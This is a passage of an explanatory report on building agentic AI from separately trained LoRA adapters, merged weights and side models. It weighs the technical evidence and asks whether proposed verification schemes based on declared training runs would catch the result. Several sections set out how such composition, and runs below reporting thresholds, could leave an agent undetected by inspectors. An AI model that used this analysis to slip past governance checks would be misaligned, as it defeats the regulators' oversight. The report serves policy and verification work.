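# Composing agentic capability from separately trained adapters and merged model weights

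## What is being asked, and what must one know to follow it?

Composition means joining separately trained parts into one AI model or system. Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, do it in three main ways. They attach a small trained add-on, called an adapter, to a finished model; they merge several finished models by doing arithmetic on their weights, the numbers a model learns in training; or they run a second model alongside the first to steer it. This is ordinary engineering, done mostly to save money and effort. It concerns regulators because some proposals would judge a model by how its developer trained it, and a composed product has more than one training history.

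### Tools, agents and declared runs

The proposals discussed here would permit powerful AI tools but forbid, or tightly control, general systems that act on their own. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) argues that the risk is most acute when one system combines high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. He would steer developers towards "Tool AI", which stays under reliable human control. Under his tiers, a developer would register before training a model that is strong in two of those properties, and would need prior approval of a safety plan for a model strong in all three. Whether a capable, general model also counts as autonomous can therefore determine whether its developer needs that approval.

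Aguirre counts a system as autonomous if it carries out many-step tasks without much human oversight, or if it "can easily be made to" do so. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a 2026 US bill from Sanders and Casar that targets superintelligence rather than agents as such, similarly covers systems that "can easily be modified to exhibit" the abilities it would ban. Either wording makes a model's status depend on what someone could add to it. Aguirre concedes in a footnote that it may be hard to create a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous.

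An inspector could check such a line by testing the finished model or by looking at how the developer made it. The second approach requires a training declaration, which is the developer's statement to a regulator or verifier of how it trained the model. The closest thing to a worked-out version is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that wants to halt the race to superintelligence. Under this proposal, governments would report every training run above a set size before it starts, including all the training code, all the data and an estimate of the compute, meaning the total arithmetic the run will use. Inspectors from the United States and China would then check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list, and either country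 could refuse.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) proposed that developers give a verifier a "training transcript" of data, code and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), and described checks that can use as little as 1.3% of the original run's compute. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the verifier also takes snapshots of models from the developer's chips and asks for a legitimate transcript to match each one. Aguirre mentions a hardware variant, "attested training", in which the training procedure produces cryptographic proof of the code, data and compute used to train a model.

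Combining the distinction between tools and agents with the inspection of training runs gives a checkable rule. Developers declare each run, inspectors search it for agentic reinforcement learning (the kind of training that most directly teaches a model to act), and a model whose run contains none counts as a tool. Neither Aguirre nor Scher and colleagues propose exactly this rule, but it is attractive because agentic reinforcement learning usually leaves clear evidence in code and data, such as practice environments, tool calls, and rewards for finished tasks.

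### What training does to a model

A language model consists mostly of numbers called weights, with billions or trillions of them in large models. The weights set how strongly each part of the network influences the next, and training adjusts them. Word suggestions on a phone keyboard work the same way on a smaller scale. The keyboard suggests "you" after "thank" because training set its weights to make "you" likely.

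Language models are trained in stages. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the first, pre-training, in which developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. The model learns to predict what comes next, so it can finish "two eggs and a cup of" with "flour", but it may respond to a question with more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. The report calls the resulting model the base model. Engineers who work with adapters and merges use the term more loosely, for whatever model they add to, even one that has had much further training. This looser sense is the useful one for composition.

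Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training by imitation. For example, a shop might collect thousands of good replies to complaints about late parcels and train the model to produce similar ones. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes attempts, something scores them, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. RL needs no example answers, so a developer can train a model on sudoku using just a program that checks finished grids.

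Agentic capability is the ability to pursue a goal over many steps by choosing actions, using tools and reacting to results. If someone asks for the cheapest train to Leeds on Friday morning, a plain chatbot explains how to look for one. An agent searches for trains, tries the next one if the first is full, fills in the booking form and asks the user before it pays.

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, a survey of more than five hundred works, give the difference between agentic RL and the older kind a precise form. In the older kind the model receives one prompt and gives one reply, $a$, which earns one score, $r(a)$. Training looks for weights $\theta$ that make the average score as high as possible:

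$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\,[\,r(a)\,]$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ stands for the model's behaviour under those weights. In agentic RL an attempt $\tau$ runs over many steps, and the sum of rewards along the way is what counts:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

At step $t$ the world is in state $s_t$, and the model sees only part of it. The model's move $a_t$ may be text or an action such as a web search, and it can change the next state. The factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The reward $R$ is typically large for completing the task, smaller for useful progress and zero otherwise. A model buying a ticket, for example, might get the full reward for putting the right ticket in the basket and a small one for reaching the timetable. Because the largest reward usually comes at the end, training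 has to determine which of the many earlier moves should get credit for it.

Zhang and colleagues treat RL as the critical mechanism for turning planning and tool use into robust agentic behaviour. If they are right, it makes sense for inspectors to look for agentic RL, but RL is not the only route to agentic skill. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) sorts the methods for getting models to use tools into prompting, supervised learning and reward-driven learning. Prompting involves no training, and supervised learning can use recordings of tasks done well. A training run without agentic RL can therefore still produce a model with some agentic skill, so the proposed rule has this weakness even when no adapters or weights are combined.

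### Three ways to join the parts

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a developer trains while the base model's own weights stay fixed. The commonest kind, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, stores each change to the weights as a product of two thin matrices. On disk there are the base model's files, untouched, and one more file that is often a hundredth of their size or less. When a user sends a request, both take part: at each layer with an adapter the software computes the base model's result and adds the adapter's correction. (An operator can also add the corrections into the weights beforehand. Then only one full-size set of files is necessary, and nothing separate runs.)

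A firm with twenty customers can keep one large model in memory and switch among twenty small adapter files, one for each, and training an adapter takes much less memory than training the whole model. People routinely publish adapters. *AgentLTL* (2026), a framework for checking whether tool-using models follow required procedures, came out with fine-tuned adapters alongside its code and benchmark. The project's RL training of a four-billion-weight model took about 317 hours on a single NVIDIA DGX Spark, a desktop machine.

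Merging starts with two or more complete models of the same shape, normally trained from the same base model. Software combines their weights at each position, in the simplest case by averaging them. The result is a single model that has the same size and speed as one of the originals and runs without them. It has no separate component that can be removed. A team that already has one model specialized for coding and another for web browsing may merge them to avoid another training run. The team then pays to serve one model instead of two.

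A side model is stored separately from the base model, whose weights never change. Both models run on each request. The side model may shift the base model's choice of each next word, or it may work at a higher level, making the plan, choosing the tools and passing parts of the job to the base model. This takes extra computing on every request but avoids retraining the large model. Products that contain several models are not unusual. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes ChatGPT as a system that combines several models of different sizes with a chat interface and web access, and GPT-5 as a model.

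### One product, two questions

Suppose a company declares a base model. It pre-trained the model on text and code, then fine-tuned it on questions and answers, and the model never practised acting in an environment. The declaration is complete and honest, and inspectors who review the code and data agree that the run contains no agentic training.

Later, a second run uses RL to train a copy of that model on office tasks such as opening files, filling in forms and booking travel. The same company may do this, or a customer, or anyone else if the weights are public. Someone then builds a product that combines the result with the declared base model. If the second run trained an adapter, the product is the base model with the adapter attached. If it changed all the copy's weights, the product may merge the copy with the declared model, or run the two side by side, with the copy directing the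 declared model.

In the simplest case, the trained copy is already an agent and composition is unnecessary. Composition matters when the developer has since released a better base model or given the existing one other specialisms, and nobody wants to pay to repeat the agentic training. It also matters when the declared model is so large that training a small addition is the only affordable option.

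To find out whether the combined system works as an agent, one has to give it tasks and observe what it does, and the paperwork has no bearing on the result. The system may fail because the adapter is too small to hold what was learned in training, because the merge weakens the skill, or because the side model plans well but the base model carries out the plan badly.

The base model's declaration remains true, but it describes a run with no agentic training, so it does not show that the product is an agent. Training records list what went into a run, not what happened to the model afterwards. *AIBoMGen* (2026) presents a platform that acts as a neutral observer of a training run and records the datasets, base model, settings and outputs. Its record of a later agentic training run would list the declared model as an input, but the declared model's own record could not include that later run.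 Because the platform covers only the training step, neither record would include a subsequent merge.

The wording of a rule can create the same gap. Scher and colleagues define a training run as any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters. Training an adapter fits that definition, but on a plain reading averaging two finished models does not, because it optimises nothing. A training run can also be too small to report. Even at the roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second that NVIDIA advertises as the DGX Spark's peak, the 317 hours behind *AgentLTL* come to about 10<sup>21</sup> operations, a tenth of the draft agreement's reporting threshold.

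Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, use "declared" to mean self-reported, and they distinguish checking declared uses of computing from ruling out undeclared ones. If both runs in the example were declared, the regulator already has the facts and lacks only a link between them. If the second run was not declared, the regulator has to detect undeclared computing, and Baker and colleagues designed their methods for thousands of chips running for months, which is far more computing than one desktop machine can do.

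A declaration could cover the finished model instead of a single training run. Aguirre already counts compute this way, adding the compute used for fine-tuning, including data preparation, to the base model's total. Recording the kinds of training as well as the amounts would reveal the second run, provided somebody reports it. Aguirre mentions merging, but as an advantage machines would have over people, who cannot transfer whole skillsets to one another, and not as a difficulty for inspectors. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests testing models for gains in capability that the known inputs do not explain. An office agent built on a model with no declared agentic training would be one example, although Scher regards such a result as grounds for further investigation, not as proof.

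A combined model poses a problem for a regulator only when it works as an agent and no declaration shows that it does. A model that can't manage a task like booking a train is of little concern, even if it is poorly documented. If the maker of a capable agent declared both training runs and the combination, the rules can treat the result like any other agent.

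## Can a small adapter hold what agentic training teaches?

In the example above, everything the office agent learns from its RL run has to fit into an adapter file that is often less than a hundredth the size of the model. On mathematics problems, adapters far smaller than that have matched full fine-tuning, which can change every weight. Researchers have less evidence about long tasks with tools, but it suggests that adapters can hold agentic skills learned partly by RL. Results conflict on skills learned by imitation alone.

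### What LoRA adds to a weight matrix

A language model stores most of its weights in matrices. A matrix $W$ with $d_{out}$ rows and $d_{in}$ columns turns a list of $d_{in}$ numbers, $x$, into a list of $d_{out}$ numbers, $Wx$. Full fine-tuning can change any entry of $W$. LoRA freezes $W$ and trains a correction to it:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Here $A$ has $r$ rows and $d_{in}$ columns, and $B$ has $d_{out}$ rows and $r$ columns, so $BA$ has the same shape as $W$. Training adjusts only $A$ and $B$. The developer chooses the rank $r$ in advance. The constant $\alpha$, often 32, sets the strength of the correction, and dividing by $r$ keeps the speed of early training about the same at any rank.

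$A$ reduces the input to $r$ numbers, and $B$ turns those numbers into a change in the output. At rank 1, $A$ produces a single number, and $B$ adds one fixed pattern to the output, scaled by that number. For instance, $A$ might respond to signs that a tool has just returned an error, and $B$ might push the output towards trying again, though real adapters seldom have such clear-cut roles. $B$ starts as all zeros, so a new adapter has no effect until training changes $B$.

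In Llama 3.1 8B, Meta's eight-billion-weight model, one matrix in each layer turns 4,096 numbers into 14,336, so it has 4,096 × 14,336 = 58,720,256 weights. A rank-16 correction to that matrix needs 16 × (4,096 + 14,336) = 294,912 weights, about 0.5% as many, and a rank-1 correction needs 18,432. Each matrix gets its own correction, so a rank-1 adapter for the whole model has about three million weights.

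The software can add $\frac{\alpha}{r}B(Ax)$ to $Wx$ on each request, or the operator can fold the correction into $W$ beforehand. The output is the same apart from rounding. *MinT* (2026), which describes a training and serving system from Mind Lab, compares the two methods on Alibaba's four-billion-weight Qwen model. The rank-32 adapter takes up 252 MiB and the full model 8 GB. Loading the adapter took 0.036 seconds, while producing and loading a folded-in model took 72 seconds. The folded-in model then generated text about a third faster than the model with a separate adapter.

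### Rank 1 on mathematics

The main evidence on how small an adapter can be comes from *LoRA Without Regret*, which John Schulman and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines published in September 2025. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with adapters of rank 1 to 512 and compared them with full fine-tuning. For every condition they tried a range of learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the weights, and kept the best one. The best rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, so a comparison that uses one rate for both will handicap one of them.

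In Thinking Machines' SFT experiments, models learned to imitate example answers from two public datasets, one for following instructions and one for reasoning. High-rank adapters improved at the same pace as full fine-tuning. Low-rank adapters kept up at first but then fell behind, sooner at lower ranks. Thinking Machines interpret this as the adapter running out of capacity.

With RL, by contrast, even rank-1 adapters reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning. The researchers trained the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on school and competition mathematics, with a reward for a correct final answer. They chose Llama because Qwen's pre-training had included data that improves mathematical performance, which makes it hard to tell what RL adds. In a larger test with Qwen3-8B on DeepMath, a bigger and harder set of problems, the learning curves were nearly identical at every rank they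 tried. Both adapters and full fine-tuning also led models to backtrack and check their own work.

Other groups have since used LoRA for RL on both small and very large models. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), a review, cites a project that substantially improved the reasoning of a 1.5-billion-weight model for about $9. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) reports a rank-32 run on Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion weights. After twelve hours of training on 64 GPUs, the model solved 23 of 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, up from 13. Answers had a length limit, so some of the gain may come from learning to stay within it.

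Training a small adapter still takes most of the compute that full fine-tuning takes, however. For a matrix with $N$ rows and columns, full fine-tuning takes $N^2$ multiplications to compute the output, $N^2$ to pass the error signal back, and $N^2$ to work out how $W$ should change. LoRA replaces only the last $N^2$, with about $6Nr$. With $N$ = 4,096 and $r$ = 32, the total falls by about a third, from 50 million to 34 million. RL also has to generate all the attempts, and *Miles v0.1* (2026), a paper on a training system, lists only the training step and the weight update as stages that LoRA makes lighter. LoRA mainly saves memory, so a compute threshold that counts the work done in the frozen base model would still cover most of the adapter runs that it would cover if they used full fine-tuning.

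### One bit per attempt

Thinking Machines had expected rank 1 to be enough, because RL on mathematics provides very little information. Their run used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each. If each attempt tells the training software only whether the answer was right, it provides at most one bit, and the whole run provides

$$10{,}000 \times 32 \times 1 = 320{,}000 \text{ bits}.$$

The rank-1 adapter has about three million weights, almost ten times that number. Earlier research they cite found that networks can store about two bits per weight, which widens the margin further. They apply the same reasoning to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model. Its 5.3 million training attempts provided at most 5.3 million bits, and they predict that a low-rank adapter could reproduce the result.

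SFT, which trains a model to imitate example answers, provides much more information than RL. The model can learn from every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer, and a typical dataset contains about one bit per token. When attempts run to thousands of tokens, RL provides roughly a thousandth as much information per token as SFT.

For right-or-wrong rewards, one bit per attempt is a generous estimate. If a model succeeds with probability $p$, an attempt provides on average

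$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This equals 1 when half the attempts succeed and 0.29 when one in twenty does. When none succeed it is zero, and the model learns nothing at all. That last case matters for agents, which may fail every attempt at a long task.

Agentic training can also break the assumption by using finer-grained rewards or giving them at every step. A reward with a thousand possible levels can carry up to ten bits, so an attempt with a separate reward of that kind at each of 40 steps can carry up to 400. At that rate, 320,000 attempts would provide up to 128 million bits, far more than a rank-1 adapter on an eight-billion-weight model can store. A rank-32 adapter, with nearly 100 million weights, could still hold that much. Long attempts take a lot of compute, however, so agentic runs tend to use far fewer of them.

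The argument also has a gap when applied to agents. Thinking Machines write each update as the product of two parts, one depending on the text of the attempt and the other on its reward. Only the second part carries information about what the reward favours, so the amount of information in it limits what the update can teach about that. In mathematics the model generates the text itself, but an agent's attempt also includes search results, error messages and web pages, which contain facts about the environment that may be new to the model. The one-bit limit does not cover what the model learns from them. Thinking Machines also warn that the one-bit figure may hold only for the family of RL methods they used.

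Nor does room in an adapter guarantee that training will make good use of it.

### Where small adapters fall short

Thinking Machines found three conditions in which LoRA did worse than full fine-tuning. When an imitation dataset was too large for the adapter, training became less efficient but did not plateau. In some settings, LoRA also handled large batches (many examples per training step) less well, and raising the rank did not help. Adapters confined to the model's attention matrices, which move information between words, did worse than adapters on the rest of the network, even when both had about 250 million weights. Only dataset size is a limit on what the adapter can hold; developers choose where to place adapters and, to a large extent, the batch size.

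Work from 2026 adds a stranger problem. Kazakov and Javat (2026), in *Structure Over Scale*, trained Qwen3 8B on the 5,399 hardest DeepMath problems. They used GRPO, a common RL method that samples several answers to each problem and rewards those that beat the group's average. Small adapters did well, and large ones failed almost completely:

| Rank | Trained weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 million | 79.3% |
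| 8 | 22 million | 78.1% |
| 32 | 87 million | 77.3% |
| 64 | 174 million | 73.1% |
| 128 | 348 million | 4.7% |
| 256 | 696 million | 2.3% |
| Full fine-tuning | about 8 billion | 77.3% |

Doubling the batch size lowered the rank-64 adapter's score further, to 8.7%, and a second run with a different random seed gave almost the same score.

This seems to contradict Thinking Machines, which saw no such collapse at rank 128 with the same base model. The training recipe most likely explains the difference, because Kazakov and Javat used the same learning rate and schedule at every rank, while Thinking Machines searched for the best learning rate each time. Kazakov and Javat acknowledge that tuning for each rank could move the point of collapse. They also found that the rank-256 adapter's changes covered only about 18 effective directions, so it used little of its extra capacity. Their work is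 therefore good evidence that large adapters are easy to train badly, but it does little to show that RL needs them.

The pattern can reverse with very small models. In *Plasticity vs. Rigidity*, Khan, Tafveez and Bhatti (2026) used RL to train models of at most 1.5 billion weights for a day on one GPU. Adapters of rank 8 achieved little. Rank 256 raised one model's score on a competition test from 28.9% to 40.0%, but it sharply reduced the accuracy of a model already specialized in mathematics. Some runs had fewer than 300 updates because of the limited budget, so these results may show how fast an adapter learns rather than how much it can hold.

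Rank also seems to affect how far RL moves a model from its starting point. Rottman, Tonin and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning*, derived an upper limit on this drift. They measured it by the KL divergence, which is zero when the trained and original models give every output the same probability and grows as they differ. For a simplified one-layer network the limit is

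$$D_{KL} \le \mu e^{\mu}, \qquad \mu = \sqrt{rk}\,\big(\lVert B_0\rVert\,\lVert\Delta A\rVert + \lVert A_0\rVert\,\lVert\Delta B\rVert\big),$$

up to a small error term. Here $k$ is the number of inputs, $A_0$ and $B_0$ are the starting matrices, $\Delta A$ and $\Delta B$ are the changes from training, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the most a matrix can stretch a vector. The rank enters because a change confined to $r$ directions can have a total size at most $\sqrt{r}$ times its largest stretch.

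The theory is only suggestive. The proof assumes that $B$ starts at random values, while in practice it starts at zero, and an upper limit doesn't show that drift will reach it. The experiments are more informative. In 300-step runs on models of one to three billion weights, drift was about ten times as large at ranks of 64 and above as at ranks of 16 and below, yet accuracy hardly changed. In one model, full fine-tuning collapsed to zero reward when the researchers removed the usual penalty on drift, while a rank-16 adapter did equally well with and without it. The experiments used one random seed, but the result fits with the success of low ranks elsewhere and suggests that a small adapter limits drift during RL with little loss of performance.

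A rule should not treat an adapter's size as a measure of what the adapter does. Based on these results, exempting adapters below some rank would exempt some that work as well as full fine-tuning.

The results so far are all from mathematics, where one prompt gets one reply. When Kazakov and Javat trained the same model on logic puzzles instead, a rank-8 LoRA adapter solved 11.8% of the test puzzles and the fully fine-tuned model solved 19.1%. That was a single run, and scores on their mathematics test varied by eight to eleven points between seeds.

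### Agentic skills learned by imitation

In *Skill-to-LoRA*, Zhang and Qi (2026) tried to replace written instructions with adapters. Developers often give a coding agent a "skill" file that describes how to do one kind of job, such as setting up automatic tests. The agent has to reread the file at every step. For each of 21 skill files, a language model wrote requests that called for the skill, then answered them with the file in view. Zhang and Qi then trained a separate rank-16 adapter for each skill to give the same answers without the file. Each adapter had about six million weights, or 0.022% of the 27 billion in the base model, Qwen3.6-27B. A few dozen training examples were enough, and in a test on one skill, 64 worked better than 128.

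The agent then attempted 210 software tasks, ten for each skill. It completed 59 with no help, 54 with the skill file in its prompt and 65 with the matching adapter. The adapter's gain of six tasks over no help could easily be chance. The controls are more informative. Zhang and Qi compared separate adapters for six skills with a single adapter trained on pooled examples, and the separate adapters did better on all six. On one skill, the agent completed seven of ten tasks with the separate adapter and three with the shared one. In another test, the pass rate was 46.7% with the correct adapters, 36.7% with the adapter for the most similar other skill and 35.6% with the adapter for the least similar. Even with the wrong adapters, the pass rate was well above that of the model with no adapter. So part of the benefit was specific to the skill, and part was a general improvement that almost any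 of the adapters would bring.

The training answers in this experiment were short written explanations with snippets of code, each under 700 words. The adapters were not trained in an environment, and to an inspector the training set would look much like ordinary questions and answers about software. However, the base model was already a working agent. The adapters changed how it did certain jobs, and the experiment gives no reason to think that such data could turn a model without agentic training into an agent.

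*Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank* (2026) reports a much less favourable result. It trained Qwen3-8B on recorded conversations in which an assistant followed a set procedure, such as handling an insurance claim, and used another language model to grade the results. On the insurance task, full fine-tuning scored 4.47 for task success and a rank-128 adapter scored 2.10. On average across all criteria, a rank-32 adapter scored 2.17 points lower than full fine-tuning on insurance and 0.90 points lower on Zoom customer support.

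The title attributes the gap to rank, but the numbers fit that explanation badly. Raising the rank from 32 to 128 gave the adapter four times as many weights and closed only 0.24 points of the insurance gap. A rank-32 adapter on this model has about 87 million weights and could store some 170 million bits. At one bit per token, 2,700 conversations would fill it only if they averaged more than 60,000 tokens each. Something other than storage capacity probably limited the adapters. One candidate is the learning rate, which differs greatly between LoRA and full fine-tuning. Another is that long procedures require changes that are hard to reach by training two thin matrices, even if the matrices could store them. Repeating the comparison with a separate search for the best settings at each rank would decide between these explanations, but nobody has done this yet.

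Training an adapter by imitation can also damage what the model already knew. *Internalizing Tool Knowledge in Small Language Models via QLoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes training small models to plan with a set of tools without seeing the tools' descriptions. Planning improved as the adapter's rank increased to 32, then got slightly worse at 64. On multiple-choice tests of general knowledge, one model kept about 80% of its original performance and another only 61%. Adapters with smaller ranks preserved more of that performance.

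### Agentic skills learned by RL

*From History to State* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest test of RL on many-step tasks. Its method, constant-context skill learning, trains one adapter for each family of tasks, such as shopping on a particular website. Each adapter has about 2% as many weights as the base model. At every step, an ordinary program gives the model a short note on its progress, such as which options it has selected and which remain, in place of the full history. Each adapter first learns to imitate successful attempts and is then trained with RL, in which the same program awards points for progress.

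On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the untrained Qwen3-8B model bought the right item in 23.6% of tests when it had the progress note. Imitation raised this to 62.2%, and RL then raised it to 76.8%. After both stages, the model also completed 89.6% of household tasks in unfamiliar simulated rooms and 66.4% of unfamiliar tasks in a simulated science laboratory. Across four base models, RL added 13 to 28 percentage points on the household tasks, 15 to 19 on shopping and 5 to 15 in the laboratory. All the main training runs fitted on one GPU.

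These gains are too large and consistent to be noise, and they show that an adapter can hold what a model learns from RL about acting over many steps. Xie and colleagues did not run full fine-tuning with the same method, so we don't know whether it would have done better. Their scores are close to the best published results on all three benchmarks, but those results come from studies that used different methods and data.

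When the researchers trained without the progress note, success on WebShop fell from 76.8% to 61.2%, so part of the agent's skill lay in a hand-written program rather than in the adapter. An adapter for one family of tasks also does not give the model the skills for another, so a developer has to train a new adapter for each family or train one on several together. Training one on several worked well here, and a single adapter for all the household tasks reached 88.1% in unfamiliar rooms. The shared adapter in Skill-to-LoRA did much worse than the separate ones, but it had learned only from imitation and from far fewer examples.

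These are small models in toy environments. Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, come closer to real office work. The team, from the data company Surge AI, used a rank-32 adapter to train Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a model with 122 billion weights. It practised on 363 tasks involving spreadsheets, calendars, files and web browsers. A successful attempt typically took 30 to 40 turns of tool use. Scores rose on a held-out set of similar tasks and on five outside benchmarks:

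| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out office tasks | 10.0% | 27.5% |
| Toolathlon (varied tool use) | 22.2% | 31.8% |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 54.8% | 60.1% |
| BFCL-V4 (calling software functions) | 55.7% | 59.2% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 20.5% | 26.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line work) | 44.9% | 47.7% |

The two software benchmarks matter most because the training tasks included no software engineering. The trained model also ran a formal test in 73.3% of its SWE-Bench Pro attempts, up from 37.5%. An adapter can evidently hold general working habits as well as routines for one website. But the gains on most of the outside benchmarks are modest, and they come from one training run with no full fine-tuning run for comparison.

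It is also unclear how much of this came from RL. The base model seldom completed the practice tasks, so a right-or-wrong reward would have given it little to learn from. Mehta and colleagues therefore first trained it to imitate 3,000 successful attempts by another model, Kimi K2.6. They then ran RL with a reward for partial success, but did not measure the two stages separately. By a rough count, imitation probably supplied most of the information. One pass of RL over 363 tasks, with eight attempts at each, makes 2,904 attempts, or about 29,000 bits even at ten bits per attempt. The 3,000 recorded attempts, at 80,000 to 100,000 tokens each, contain up to 300 million bits by the one-bit-per-token estimate. Much of that is tool output, which developers usually don't train a model to imitate, but imitation would still supply far more information without it. More information need not mean more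 skill, however. In the experiments by Xie and colleagues, RL added a good deal to what imitation had taught.

Developers can evidently run RL through adapters on models far larger than this one. *MinT* covers LoRA training on Kimi K2, which has just over a trillion weights, and *Miles v0.1* provides tested recipes for several large models from the Kimi and GLM families. But among the largest models, the results for Kimi K3 are on mathematics and those for Kimi K2 are on a number puzzle. The 122-billion-weight model is the largest with scores on long tasks that use tools.

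All the base models in these agentic experiments could already act as agents to some degree. Without an adapter, Qwen3.6-27B completed 59 software tasks and Qwen3.5-122B-A10B completed almost half of Terminal-Bench 2. The kind of rule described earlier would apply to a declared model with no agentic training, which might start much lower. RL alone could then fail with an adapter of any size, because a model that never succeeds earns no reward to learn from. Kazakov and Javat saw a similar result in mathematics, where the recipe that took Qwen3 8B to 79% left Llama 3.1 8B below 4% with every adapter they tried. A developer in that position would probably have to begin with imitation, as Surge AI did. The evidence on how well adapters learn long procedures by imitation is the weakest of all.

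## How does merging weights combine skills?

Full fine-tuning changes a model's weights, as an adapter does, and subtracting the original weights from the fine-tuned ones gives that change. Merging means adding several such changes to one model. If two or three specialists (models fine-tuned for one domain each) share a starting point, the merged model often keeps most of what each could do, without training on the combination. It loses more of those abilities as more specialists are merged, and on current language models, more elaborate merging methods have not reliably beaten simple addition.

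### Task vectors

Let $\theta_0$ be all the weights of the starting model in one long list, and $\theta_t$ the same list after fine-tuning on task $t$. The task vector is the difference between them, and a merged model is the starting model plus a weighted sum of task vectors:

$$\tau_t = \theta_t - \theta_0, \qquad \theta_{merged} = \theta_0 + \sum_t \lambda_t\,\tau_t$$

The number $\lambda_t$ sets the strength of each skill. A single task vector with $\lambda = 1$ gives back the fine-tuned model, and $n$ task vectors with every $\lambda_t = 1/n$ give the plain average of the $n$ models. For a LoRA adapter, the task vector of each weight matrix is the correction $\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$, so adapters can be merged in the same way. The software has to multiply each pair $BA$ before adding, because adding the $A$ matrices and the $B$ matrices separately would create mixed terms such as $B_1A_2$,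 which neither training run produced.

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* and tried three operations, the first of which was addition. They fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images with text, separately on eight tasks, such as recognising traffic signs and classifying satellite photographs, to produce eight specialists. A model with two of the task vectors kept on average 98.9% of the specialists' accuracy on those two tasks. With all eight vectors, the best merged model kept 91.2% and was no larger than a single specialist.

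Subtracting a task vector weakens a skill. In the largest CLIP model, this cut average accuracy on the unwanted task from 64.8% to 19.0%, while accuracy on a general image test fell only from 75.5% to 72.9%. Ilharco and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early language model, on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, and the model predicted ordinary text almost as well as before. Subtracting a random vector of the same size had almost no effect on toxicity, so the effect depends on the direction of the change and not just its size.

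The third operation works by analogy. Suppose a developer has labelled Amazon reviews (positive or negative) but only unlabelled Yelp reviews. The developer can build a vector for judging Yelp reviews from three others:

$$\tau_{\text{Yelp, judging}} = \tau_{\text{Amazon, judging}} + \big(\tau_{\text{Yelp, text}} - \tau_{\text{Amazon, text}}\big)$$

With the smallest language model tested, this raised accuracy on Yelp from 88.6% to 89.9%, about half the way to the 91.1% reached by training on labelled Yelp reviews. With the largest model, it added only 0.1 points.

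### Why a mixture of two models can work at all

Nothing in the formula guarantees a working model. A neural network's output depends on its weights in a complicated, non-linear way, and the midpoint between two good networks is usually a bad one. Researchers measure this with the loss barrier. The loss, $L$, is the error score that training tries to reduce. For two models $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ with similar losses, the barrier is the worst loss on the straight line between them, minus the average loss at the two ends. In the form that *BUMP* (2026) gives,

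$$\text{barrier} = \max_{0\le s\le 1} L\big((1-s)\,\theta_A + s\,\theta_B\big) - \tfrac12\big(L(\theta_A)+L(\theta_B)\big).$$

If the barrier is close to zero, the models have linear mode connectivity, meaning every mixture of the two works about as well as the original models.

*Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) tests when two networks can be averaged without losing accuracy. The experiment trained two copies of an image classifier on the same data in different random orders. When the copies split at the very start of training, the average of their weights did no better than guessing for all but the smallest network. When one network was trained for a while before being split, averaging no longer raised the error. The split had to come after 3% of training for a small network and after 20% for a larger one. Early training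 evidently settles which region of good solutions a network will end up in, and copies that split later stay in the same region.

Fine-tuning starts long after that point. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang, 2020) compared pairs of image models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained weights with pairs trained from random weights. There was no barrier between the fine-tuned models, but there were clear barriers between the others, even when both models in a pair started from the same random weights. The fine-tuned models were also much closer together, with a distance of 193 between two of them on one set of photographs, compared with 815 for two models trained from random weights.

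Models without a shared history are also hard to merge because their neurons may be in different orders. The neurons in a layer have no natural sequence, and shuffling them along with their connected weights doesn't change what the network computes. Two networks may therefore both detect wheels, one at neuron 5 and the other at neuron 900, and averaging them position by position mixes wheels with something unrelated. *Git Re-Basin* (2022) showed that software can sometimes reorder one network's neurons to match the other's, which nearly removes the barrier between separately trained networks. This is the main exception to the need for a common ancestor. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) still names only two routes to linear connectivity, sharing an early stretch of training or reordering the weights.

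### When one skill leaves another alone

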